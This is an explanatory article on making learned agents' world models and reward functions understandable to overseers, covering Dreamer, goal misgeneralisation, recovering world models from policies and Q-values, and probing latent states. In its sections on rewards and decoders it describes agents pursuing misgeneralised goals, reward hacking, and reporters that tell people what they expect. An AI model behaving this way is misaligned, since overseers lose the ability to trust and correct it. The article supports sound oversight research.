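# Human-comprehensible world models and reward functions in learned agents

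## What a world model and a reward function are, and what it takes to understand them

A learned agent is a computer program that acts in an environment, such as a game or a building, and whose behaviour comes more from training on data than from rules a programmer wrote. Many learned agents contain a world model, which is a learned predictor of how the environment changes when the agent acts. Most are also trained with a reward function, which scores states or steps and so defines success. When both are neural networks, engineers can print out every number in them and still be unable to say what the agent predicts or which outcomes score well, because the numbers aren't labelled with concepts such as "chair" or "tidy".

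Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, and in AI safety study whether people can get those numbers into a form they understand. They often discuss such questions using the example of a household cleaning robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems, phrased each problem as a question about a cleaning robot, and the basic terms are easiest to understand with the same example.

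### A robot and a room

Suppose the room has crumbs on the table, a half-full wine glass next to them, and a heap of papers on the floor, one of which the owner needs on Monday. The environment state is the full set of facts that affect what can happen next, including where every object lies, how much wine is in the glass, and how much charge the battery holds. The robot receives only a partial view of this state, called an observation. Here the observation is a camera image, in which a vase may hide the glass. An action is a motor command, and the policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action.

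Researchers usually model this setting as a partially observable Markov decision process. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) lists its components as a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, an emission function giving the probability of each observation in each state, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's objective is a policy that maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1}$. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to the next one. A single camera frame doesn't have this property because, for example, it can't show how fast a glass is rolling.

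So an agent with a world model has to build its own substitute for the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write such a model as two functions. An encoder $h$ turns the observations and actions so far into a latent state $z_t$, a vector of numbers that summarises the current situation. A dynamics model $\hat f$ then predicts the next one:

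$$\hat z_{t+1} = \hat f(z_t, a_t)$$

A rollout is the sequence of future latent states that the model predicts for a sequence of actions. The model produces it by taking each predicted state, together with the next action, as input for the next prediction. A rollout for the robot might cover gripping the papers, lifting them, carrying them across the room and letting go. The vectors encode whether the robot lets go over the desk or the bin, but no one can tell which by looking at them.

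### How the Dreamer agents use a world model

The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with the deep-learning version of this idea. They trained agents entirely inside a learned simulation and then moved the policies to the real environment. The Dreamer agents, from Danijar Hafner and others at Google DeepMind, are a prominent continuation. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration and was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Its training loop has four steps.

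1. An encoder compresses the camera image into a representation, which together with a running memory of earlier steps makes up the latent state.
2. The actor network, which is the policy, picks an action, and a dynamics predictor produces the next latent state without any new image. Repeating this gives a rollout of 16 steps.
3. A reward predictor scores each latent state along the way, and a critic network estimates the reward still to come after the last one.
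4. The learning algorithm adjusts the actor so that actions with better-than-expected totals become more likely.

All of this happens during training. When the finished agent acts, the actor chooses each action based on the current latent state, in the 2023 paper's words "without lookahead planning". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, therefore classifies Dreamer as background planning. Other agents plan at decision time by rolling out candidate action sequences and carrying out the one that scores best. LeWM, one of the systems that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested, works this way.

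The difference matters to anyone who hopes to read an agent's plans. In a decision-time planner, the rollout helps cause the action. In Dreamer, the policy would act the same way without a rollout, so one made just before acting only forecasts what the policy would do. A good forecast is still useful, but neither an error in it nor a correction to it would by itself change what the agent does.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, keep the parts further apart in Dreamer 4. They first train the world model on video and then add separate outputs for policy, reward and value. These outputs use the world model's representations, but the task description cannot affect the world model's predictions, which depend on actions alone. The policy then trains on rollouts inside the frozen world model. The resulting agent learned from recorded data only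 to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The paper argues that this approach would be useful for robots, because letting a half-trained robot practise among real objects is often unsafe. The cleaning robot could make its mistakes with imaginary wine glasses, but if the model is wrong about how glasses tip, practising inside it won't correct the error.

Many agents have no explicit world model. PPO, the standard algorithm used as a baseline for the third version of Dreamer, adjusts a policy directly from the rewards the agent collects. *DreamerNav*, a paper on indoor robot navigation, describes this model-free approach as learning purely from interaction, with no explicit model of the environment. A cleaning robot trained this way turns images into motor commands and contains no predicted next state to decode. Its network may still contain some information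 about how the room works, which is why recovering a model from behaviour alone is a separate research problem.

### Four things that people call an agent's reward

"The agent's reward" can mean the signal used in training, a reward model, the value function, or the goal the trained agent actually pursues. Someone who extracts one of these from the agent can easily mistake it for another.

The training signal is the number that the learning algorithm receives after each step, such as one point for every item that leaves the floor. It is part of the training set-up, so a trained robot working in someone's home may never receive it again. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* stresses that the signal's effect is mechanical. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations led to the pick-up, such as routines for recognising trash and moving towards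 it. On this view, the signal shouldn't be read as a measure of how good the trained agent considers each outcome.

A reward model is a reward function learned from human feedback or behaviour instead of written by hand. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a reward model on a user's judgements and then training the agent on its output, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The paper assumes that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. This seems right for tidying, since an owner who could never program a robot can point to the cleaner of two rooms. Dreamer's reward predictor is similar, but it learns to predict whatever reward signal the designers supplied, which need not come from human judgement.

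The value function estimates the total future reward from a given state. A robot that has just fetched the bin gets no reward, because it has cleaned nothing, but the value of its state has gone up. In practice, the policy depends heavily on this estimate. Dreamer discounts reward by a factor of 0.997 per step and simulates 16 steps ahead. If reward arrived at a steady rate and the episode never ended, those 16 steps would hold about 5 per cent of the discounted total, and the value function would have to supply the rest. An overseer who inspected only the rewards in the simulated steps would miss most of what shaped the policy.

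Means and ends can also get mixed up earlier, by the people giving feedback, as when an owner praises the robot for holding the bin. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often express both people's goals and their beliefs about how to reach them. They construct a simple example in which even a slight mixture of the two produces severe misalignment.

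The goal that a trained agent pursues can differ from the one its reward function specifies. Suppose every item on the floors of the training rooms was rubbish. A robot that bins rubbish and a robot that bins whatever is on the floor would earn the same rewards there. They would behave differently only once the owner's papers were on the floor. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied failures of this kind, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. It concluded that training an agent on a reward function doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent used keys to open boxes. There were more boxes than keys in training, so collecting every key was useful. There were more keys than boxes in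 the test, and the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

More varied training doesn't always prevent goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found it in grid-world mazes even under domain randomisation, the usual practice of training across many randomly varied environments. Methods that concentrate training on environments where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable score were less prone to it, though they didn't always find the policy specified by the theory.

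How much an overseer can learn from reading a reward model therefore depends on how the agent is built. Leike and colleagues argue that whoever understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. This is nearly true of a decision-time planner that ranks its rollouts with the reward model, because it uses those scores to choose its action. The claim is much weaker for Dreamer, whose reward predictor helped train the policy but isn't used when the policy acts. A comment on the LessWrong post *agi will have learnt utility functions* makes a similar distinction between reward and value, which are sources of reinforcement that shape an agent's circuits, and goals and reward models, which are representations the agent may use in making plans.

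### Three tests for a description

For oversight, a description of a world model or a goal is comprehensible when it is faithful, it covers what matters for the decision, and an overseer can use it in the time available. For example, the robot's rollout might show it wiping the table, taking the glass to the kitchen and dropping the papers in the bin, and the owner might have ten seconds to object.

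| What the owner gets | Faithful to the rollout? | Covers the decision? | Usable in ten seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The robot will wipe the table." | Yes | No, it omits the glass and the papers | Yes |
| The predicted positions of 200 objects at each of 16 steps | Yes | Yes | No, that is 3,200 positions |
| "The glass goes to the kitchen and the papers go on the desk." | No, the papers end up in the bin | Yes | Yes |
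| "The glass goes to the kitchen and the papers go in the bin." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table-wiping sentence comes from Barker and Leonetti, who use it to show that naming the action is not enough, because that leaves open whether the robot expects objects on the table and what it would do with them. The last description is of a bad plan but still passes all three tests, which is what the owner needs.

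Coverage is hard to judge because someone has to know which facts matter before they can tell that one is missing. This applies to reward functions too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a robot that earns 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. If it has time to clean either the kitchen alone or the other two rooms together, it should clean the kitchen, which earns 3 rather than 2.5. A harmless-sounding summary for human readers, "every room counts the same", would reverse that choice, because the other two rooms would earn 2 and the kitchen only 1. The paper warns about simplified rewards used for training, but a person who relied on this summary to predict the robot's behavior would wrongly expect it to clean the attic and bedroom.

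Faithfulness has two halves, and people often run them together. A decoder is faithful when its output matches what the model represents. A world model is faithful when its latent dynamics match the environment's. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define the latter with two conditions. Let $f$ be the true transition and $r$ the map from true states to latent states. Then

$$\hat f(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a))$$

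must hold for every state and action, and no two different states may share a latent state. If bumping the table really tips the glass, the latent state predicted after the bump has to be the one the encoder would produce from seeing the tipped glass. They tested three recent systems on simple control tasks such as swinging up a pendulum, using a measure called latent rollout consistency, and found agents that earned high reward while their rollouts went wrong within a few steps. They offer these results as counterexamples and do not claim that every world model fails. Even so, good performance is no evidence that a plan read out of the model describes what will happen. A perfect translation of a bad forecast is still a bad forecast, and Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that when a translated plan and its execution disagree, their evaluation can't tell which half failed.

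### Probes and decoders

The basic tool for reading latent states is the probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity that people have a name for, such as the distance from gripper to glass. A researcher freezes the world model, collects latent states along with the true values from a simulator, fits the probe on some episodes and tests it on others. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a network with two hidden layers, held back a fifth of the episodes, and compared its errors with those of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. If a probe barely outperforms the control, it has found little information about the quantity. A low error means that the quantity can be recovered from the latent state, but not that the policy uses it. A probe is one kind of decoder, which is any learned map from latent states to something people can read, whether a number, an image or a sentence. Dreamer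 has a built-in image decoder that keeps the latent states informative during training, but the actor and critic never use the decoded images. A decoder trained to answer questions is called a reporter, and it can learn to give the answers a person would expect instead of the ones the world model supports.

### Why people want this, and three ways to get it

The most obvious use of this understanding is checking a plan before the robot carries it out. Barker and Leonetti describe a hospital robot about to dose a patient and a household robot about to carry red wine across a new carpet, where discovering a mistake afterwards is too late. A second use is catching wrong goals that ordinary testing misses, since the two robots that empty the floor into the bin behave alike in every training room. Better prediction alone won't fix a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*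 notes that if the reward model used in planning is biased, a more accurate world model can make things worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently.

People also want to understand a model so that they can state goals precisely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* observes that an objective which mentions only the task implicitly expresses indifference to everything else in the environment, including the owner's documents. To write a reward function that also requires leaving documents in the house, a designer needs to know where, if anywhere, the model represents documents.

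*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, separates post-hoc explanations, produced after an agent has learned, from intrinsic ones, where what needs explaining is readable by design. Two of the three main routes to a comprehensible model and goal follow that division. Decoding translates the contents of an opaque model without changing it. Decomposition builds the model or the reward from parts that people can read from the start, such as named objects, rules or short programs, but risks losing whatever those parts cannot express. In the third route, deliberation, people work out the model and the goal themselves, with AI assistants handling parts of the question. Its idealised form is HCH, a tree of people who each answer a question with help from copies of themselves who answer its sub-questions.

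## Recovering a world model from an agent's behaviour

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can achieve many different goals over many steps, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. This holds regardless of the agent's architecture or training, so it includes model-free agents, such as a cleaning robot trained with PPO, if they are that capable. The paper argues that, for such agents, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was wrong to claim in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from agents that keep looking and reacting without any internal representation. If Brooks were right, an overseer might find no world model in the robot to translate.

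The proof complements two familiar kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model, though the answer is often not unique. Richens and colleagues derive the world model from a policy and a set of goals, so an overseer who uses their method must already know what the agent is trying to do.

### What the agent has to be able to do

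The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without the reward function and discount factor. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the whole state. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible accidents, such as a robot shattering a glass.

Goals are formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. A simple goal is to be in one of a chosen set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form an ordered sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. A composite goal joins sequences with "or". Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal consists of two sequences of depth three, one for each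 order, joined by "or".

The agent takes a goal and the history so far and returns one action. It needn't be perfect. Its failure rate $\delta$ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent: for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the highest achievable chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 60 per cent of the time, a robot with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time. The theorem states that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ with

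$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often, and greater depth can compensate for more frequent failure. An agent that is a tenth as likely as the best possible one to achieve goals of depth 201 gives the same guarantee as an optimal agent at depth 21, because $(n-1)(1-\delta)$ equals 20 in both cases. For small $\delta$ and large $n$, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt n$ plus a term in $1/n$.

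At depth one the bound gives no information, and a separate theorem shows that no other method could do better. An agent that is optimal for every goal it must reach immediately after its first action only has to know which action makes success most likely, not how likely success is. Its choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions had identical effects, and there the probability of any given outcome could be anything from 0 to 1. The policy therefore puts no limit on any single transition probability. The conclusion on the conference poster *General agents need world models* that there is "No model-free path to AGI" thus concerns agents that pursue goals over several steps.

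### Working out one probability from a series of choices

The extraction algorithm is like offering someone a series of bets and noting where they switch sides. Suppose the gripper is above the papers, and closing it picks them up with probability 0.7. The investigator doesn't know this probability and wants to infer it from the robot's policy.

1. The investigator chooses the transition to measure. Here the state is "gripper above papers", the action is "close gripper" and the outcome is "papers held".
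2. The investigator fixes a number of attempts $m$, say ten. In each attempt the robot must get into the starting state and close the gripper, after which the papers are either held or not. Ten attempts make a goal of depth $2m+1 = 21$.
3. The investigator writes a goal with two alternatives. Either the robot closes its gripper as its very first action and then picks up the papers in at most $k$ of the ten attempts, or it does something else first, such as beeping, and picks them up in more than $k$.
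4. The investigator gives the policy this goal and records only the first action, which commits the robot to one alternative. The robot never has to carry out the attempts.
5. The investigator raises $k$ until the first action changes from beeping to closing the gripper, and calls that value $k^*$.
6. The estimate is $(k^* - \tfrac12)/m$.

The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed, because the goal requires it to close the gripper every time. Its best option is to choose the more likely alternative, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each.

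| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | First action of a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Beep |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Beep |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Close gripper |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Close gripper |

The robot switches at 7, so the estimate is 0.65. With 100 attempts it would switch at 70, giving 0.695. An imperfect robot with $\delta = 0.5$ may choose the less likely alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome gives the full transition function.

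These goals are awkward to write out because ten attempts have 1,024 possible orders of success and failure, and the formula lists each one under one of the two alternatives. Richens and colleagues therefore used a simpler algorithm, with weaker guarantees, in their experiments. It first tests whether the robot prefers to bet on one success or one failure. If the robot prefers success, the algorithm offers it a choice between ten successes in a row and $k$ failures in a row, and raises $k$ until the robot chooses the successes. In the example, ten successes have a probability of 0.028 and three failures 0.027, so the robot switches at $k^* = 3$. Solving $P^{10} = (1-P)^{2.5}$ then gives about 0.72.

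### How well the extraction worked

The researchers tested the simpler algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount of training, and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. Each agent was itself model-based: it learned a transition model and planned with it, but the algorithm used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore tests whether the extraction works, but does not show whether a model-free agent would acquire a model.

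For agents with 10,000 steps of training, the mean error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, then stayed there up to depth 600. For agents with 500 steps, deeper goals reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. The remaining error is probably in what the agent learned, which deeper goals can reveal in finer detail but can't correct. Ten thousand random steps spread over 100 state-action pairs give about 100 tries of each, and an estimate from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average for a probability of 0.2.

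Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate when the average failure rate was low. This is encouraging for practical use, since a real agent that does well on most long tasks will probably fail completely on a few.

### What the recovered probabilities leave out

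The algorithm returns probabilities for transitions between states that the investigator has already named. "Papers held" appears in the output only because someone put it in the goal. If the room were described only by pixel values, the algorithm would return a table of transitions between pixel patterns, and the owner would still not know whether the papers were going in the bin. The method therefore assumes an ontology, the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world, and cannot supply one.

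The method depends only on the policy's choices and does not locate anything in the network. A huge lookup table that made the same choices would yield the same world model. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Using only choices helps outside auditors, who can apply the algorithm without access to the network's weights. But the method may miss knowledge that a probe would find, for example in an agent that has learned how its environment works but plans badly.

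The result can describe either the environment or the agent's picture of it, depending on what the investigator assumes. The main theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the algorithm recovers the true dynamics. If the investigator instead assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, including its mistakes. The agent's own model is more useful for checking a plan, because the owner wants to find out whether the robot wrongly expects the glass to stay upright. Both versions assume that the robot pursues the goal it receives. If an agent had a misgeneralised goal, its answers wouldn't have the same meaning.

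Rare events are also a problem. Suppose an action starts a fire with probability 0.001 and, generously, that the room can always be restored. A perfect agent would bet on seeing at least one fire only if the goal included at least 693 attempts, which means a depth of at least 1,387. At any smaller depth, it would make the same choices as if fires never happened. The bound allows for this because it limits absolute error, and a small absolute error can be many times larger than the probability.

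The original proof also does not establish what an agent must learn if it sees only part of the state, as almost every robot does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to that case and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

### Planning inside a network trained without a model

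To find out whether a model-free agent uses predictions when it acts, researchers have to look inside the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A box pushed into a corner can't come out, so careless moves can make a level unsolvable. The agent, of a type called DRC, was trained on 250 million transitions and has three recurrent layers, which it updates three times before each move.

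The researchers counted an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence what it does. They guessed that such an agent might need two concepts for each square of the grid: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each is up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent later does, so the researchers could label the data only after watching whole episodes.

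The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe with 160 parameters that read the agent's internal state at a single square far outperformed one that read the same square of the puzzle, so the probes found information that the network had computed. The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow. The routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, and in some levels the agent abandoned a short route that was blocked and built a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra internal updates, the decoded plans became more accurate.

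To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers edited the plans. They built 200 levels of each of two types by rotating and reflecting 25 hand-made designs. Every level offered a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. During play, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the internal state at squares on the short route, and added an arrow pointing along the long route. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using randomly initialised probes.

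| Edited layer | Agent's own route: trained probe | Agent's own route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from probe to probe, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to make the agent take the longer route. Edits made with the trained probes worked much better in every layer, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the decoded plan. The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to solve more levels when given time to think.

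This agent has no explicit world model, but its plan influences its next action, which a rollout made just before Dreamer acts does not. Bush and colleagues decoded what the agent expects to do and where the boxes will go as a result. This is narrower than a world model, which would cover what follows from every possible action. They also chose the concepts themselves, with the help of a network whose internal layout matches the grid. They found signs of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban and in a DRC agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

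### What value functions reveal about dynamics

Many model-free agents learn Q-values, where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, a paper that Richens also worked on, show that such estimates can contain a complete world model if the agent has learned them for enough different goals. They start from the Bellman equation, which for a goal $g$ reads

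$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M(s',g)$$

where $M(s',g)$ is the value of landing in state $s'$, namely the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts $Q$ to fit the environment's transitions. Their method, P-learning, keeps $Q$ fixed and adjusts a candidate transition model $P$ until the two sides agree.

Q-values for one goal are often not enough to recover where the robot expects a move to land. Suppose the robot gets reward only for reaching its charger, which is equally far from a square by the window and a square by the door. Both squares have a value of 0.73, so a move that leads to one or the other has a Q-value of 0.73 whatever the probability of each. If the robot has also learned to go to the kitchen, the window square might have a value of 0.81 for that goal and the door square 0.59. If the move's Q-value for the kitchen is 0.744,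 then $0.81p + 0.59(1-p) = 0.744$, which gives a probability $p$ of 0.7 for landing by the window.

In general, each goal adds one equation and each possible next state adds one unknown, so an environment with random outcomes can require as many goals as it has states. Fewer are enough if each action has only a few possible next states. In a finite environment where every action has one certain outcome, one goal is enough for almost any reward function, because exact ties in value are rare. The all-or-nothing reward in the charger example does create ties. Letcher and colleagues also prove that learning values for many policies and discount factors can't generally replace using more than one goal.

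P-learning still returns a model when there are too few goals to determine it fully. In the tabular version, any part of the model that the Q-values leave undetermined stays as it was in the initial guess. An investigator could then mistake part of their initial guess for something the agent had learned.

In experiments, the method needed fewer goals than the theory requires. One test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and an agent trained on four target positions for the arm's fingertip. The agent's Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model had an error of 0.00012. This may be because training makes Q-values in neighbouring states consistent with each other even where they are wrong overall, and P-learning relies on that consistency. New policies trained entirely inside the recovered model came close to the best possible score on goals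 unlike any in the agent's training, including reaching a given joint velocity. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

A second test used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. One agent trained on four target positions and another on four target velocities. The models recovered from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But the two models share most of their error, and some of their similarity may come from the procedure used to recover both.

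Given these results, the component labelled "world model" may not be the best place to look for an agent's world model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that successful agents with inaccurate latent dynamics may hold predictive information in their policy and value networks.

P-learning needs more access than the method based on choices, since it uses the agent's Q-values, policy and reward functions, but it works with simple goals and continuous environments. Letcher and colleagues calculate that recovering a full model from choices in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions would require an agent that is competent at about 200,000 goals of depth 100. They have not tested P-learning in very large finite environments, and it doesn't apply to agents without Q-values. It also depends on a state description that people supply. The Reacher model was readable because the researchers had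 written the state as joint angles and velocities. A cleaning robot that sees its room through a camera has no such description. P-learning also doesn't yet cover agents that see only part of the state.

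## Reading the state of the environment from latent vectors

The latent state of a robot with a camera may be a vector of several hundred numbers, with the position of a wine glass encoded somewhere among them. Researchers can look for the position by decoding the vector into an image or by training a probe to extract it. They can also shift the vector along the probe's direction and check whether the model's predictions change to match.

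### Turning a latent state back into a picture

Some world models have an image decoder because they learn partly by reconstructing camera images. Saldyt and Zand, in *Distilling Symbols from Perceptual World Models*, give Dreamer's training objective, which includes the term $-\ln p(x_t \mid z_t)$, where $x_t$ is the image and $z_t$ the full latent state. The term is small when the decoder, given only the latent state, assigns a high probability to the camera image. After training, the decoder can also produce images from latent states that the model has only predicted.

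*DREAMSTEER* (2026) contains pictures of this kind for several robots. The model receives one real frame and a sequence of actions, then predicts what follows without seeing further images. A frozen decoder turns each prediction into an image, which is shown next to the real frame. In rollouts where a robot toggles a light switch, the light in the decoded images turns on or off. The owner of a cleaning robot could watch decoded images of the papers dropping into the bin without learning anything about vectors.

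But a decoded picture shows only what a camera could see, so it leaves out speed, and it doesn't mark which details matter. Zenke Lab's *New paper: Dreamer-CDP*, a post announcing a version of Dreamer without image reconstruction, points out that learning from reconstruction can make an agent focus on visually rich details that have nothing to do with its task. A patterned carpet, for example, fills far more pixels than a glass. A decoder may also draw a table in its usual place because the table was there in every training image, even if the latent state doesn't encode it.

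Other world models have no image decoder. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced LeWM, which is trained only to predict the next latent vector and to keep the vectors spread out in a Gaussian distribution so that they don't all become the same. Researchers train probes afterwards to read its latent states.

### How a probe works and which controls it needs

Researchers used probes on board-game networks before applying them to world models. In 2022 McGrath and colleagues used them to study which human chess concepts AlphaZero had acquired. In 2023 Li and colleagues recovered the board position from a network trained only to predict Othello moves, and Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes were enough to do this.

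A linear probe is a weighted sum. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robot policies while they run, writes it as

$$\phi(z) = w^\top z + b$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in the latent vector $z$, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose a probe for the distance from the glass to the table's edge has weights $(10, -20, 4)$ and constant 8. For the latent state $(0.2, -1.0, 0.5)$ it returns $2 + 20 + 2 + 8 = 32$ centimetres. The researcher chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on training examples, usually with a small penalty on large weights, which makes the method ridge regression.

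The usual score is $R^2$, which equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) uses both kinds on latent states like LeWM's. It treats a good linear score as a sign that the quantity has a simple linear encoding, and a good nonlinear score as a sign of a more entangled one. A powerful enough probe can compute a quantity that the model itself never computed, so researchers compare a probe's score with several controls.

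| Control | What a good score on the control would mean |
|---|---|
| The same probe, trained on shuffled labels | The test rewards something other than reading the latent state |
| The same probe on an untrained network | The score owes little to what the model learned |
| The same probe on the raw pixels | The quantity was easy to read before the model processed the image |

The split between training and test data matters too. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a probe tested on randomly chosen frames may have been trained on near-copies of them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoided this by holding out whole episodes for testing.

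### Probing two Atari simulators

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models that had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each image into 16 tokens, each one of 512 possible codes, and a transformer predicts the tokens that come next. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which generates the next image by removing noise in steps. Zhang took 10,000 frames per game, read the true positions and scores from the Atari's memory, and trained probes on every layer. The best scores for Breakout were these:

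| Quantity | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

We learn little from the near-perfect results for the paddle and the score, because a linear probe can read both from the raw pixels. The ball is a better test, and there the models' latent states far outperform both the pixels and an untrained network, which scored about −1.2. Even so, with an $R^2$ of 0.58 for the ball's height, the errors are about 65 per cent as large as those from always guessing the average height. In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes read the ball's position with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95.

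Most of this information is present in IRIS before any prediction happens. The component that compresses the image already scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raises this by only 0.02. Zhang interprets this to mean that the compressor handles positions and the transformer handles how things change. That is plausible, but the probes can't confirm it, because each reads a single frame and none targets velocity.

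The choice of probe can matter a lot. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a nonlinear probe scored 0.91. Someone who had tried only linear probes there would have concluded that the layer did not encode the ball's horizontal position.

Zhang also examined IRIS's 40 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which tokens influence a prediction. A typical head attended to the equivalent of three to six equally weighted tokens, and the most selective heads focused on different regions of the screen. When Zhang replaced tokens one at a time, replacing the token covering the score and bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. A token's importance correlated moderately with its distance from the ball in Breakout (about 0.56) and weakly in Pong (0.13). Both games are two-dimensional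 and have only a few moving objects, so it's unclear whether such simple encodings would appear in a model of a cluttered room.

### Moving a latent state along a probe's direction

To test whether the model uses what a probe finds, a researcher changes the latent state in the direction of the probe's weights,

$$z' = z + \alpha \hat w$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. If the model uses the probed position of the ball, pushing the state towards "further right" should make it predict a ball further right.

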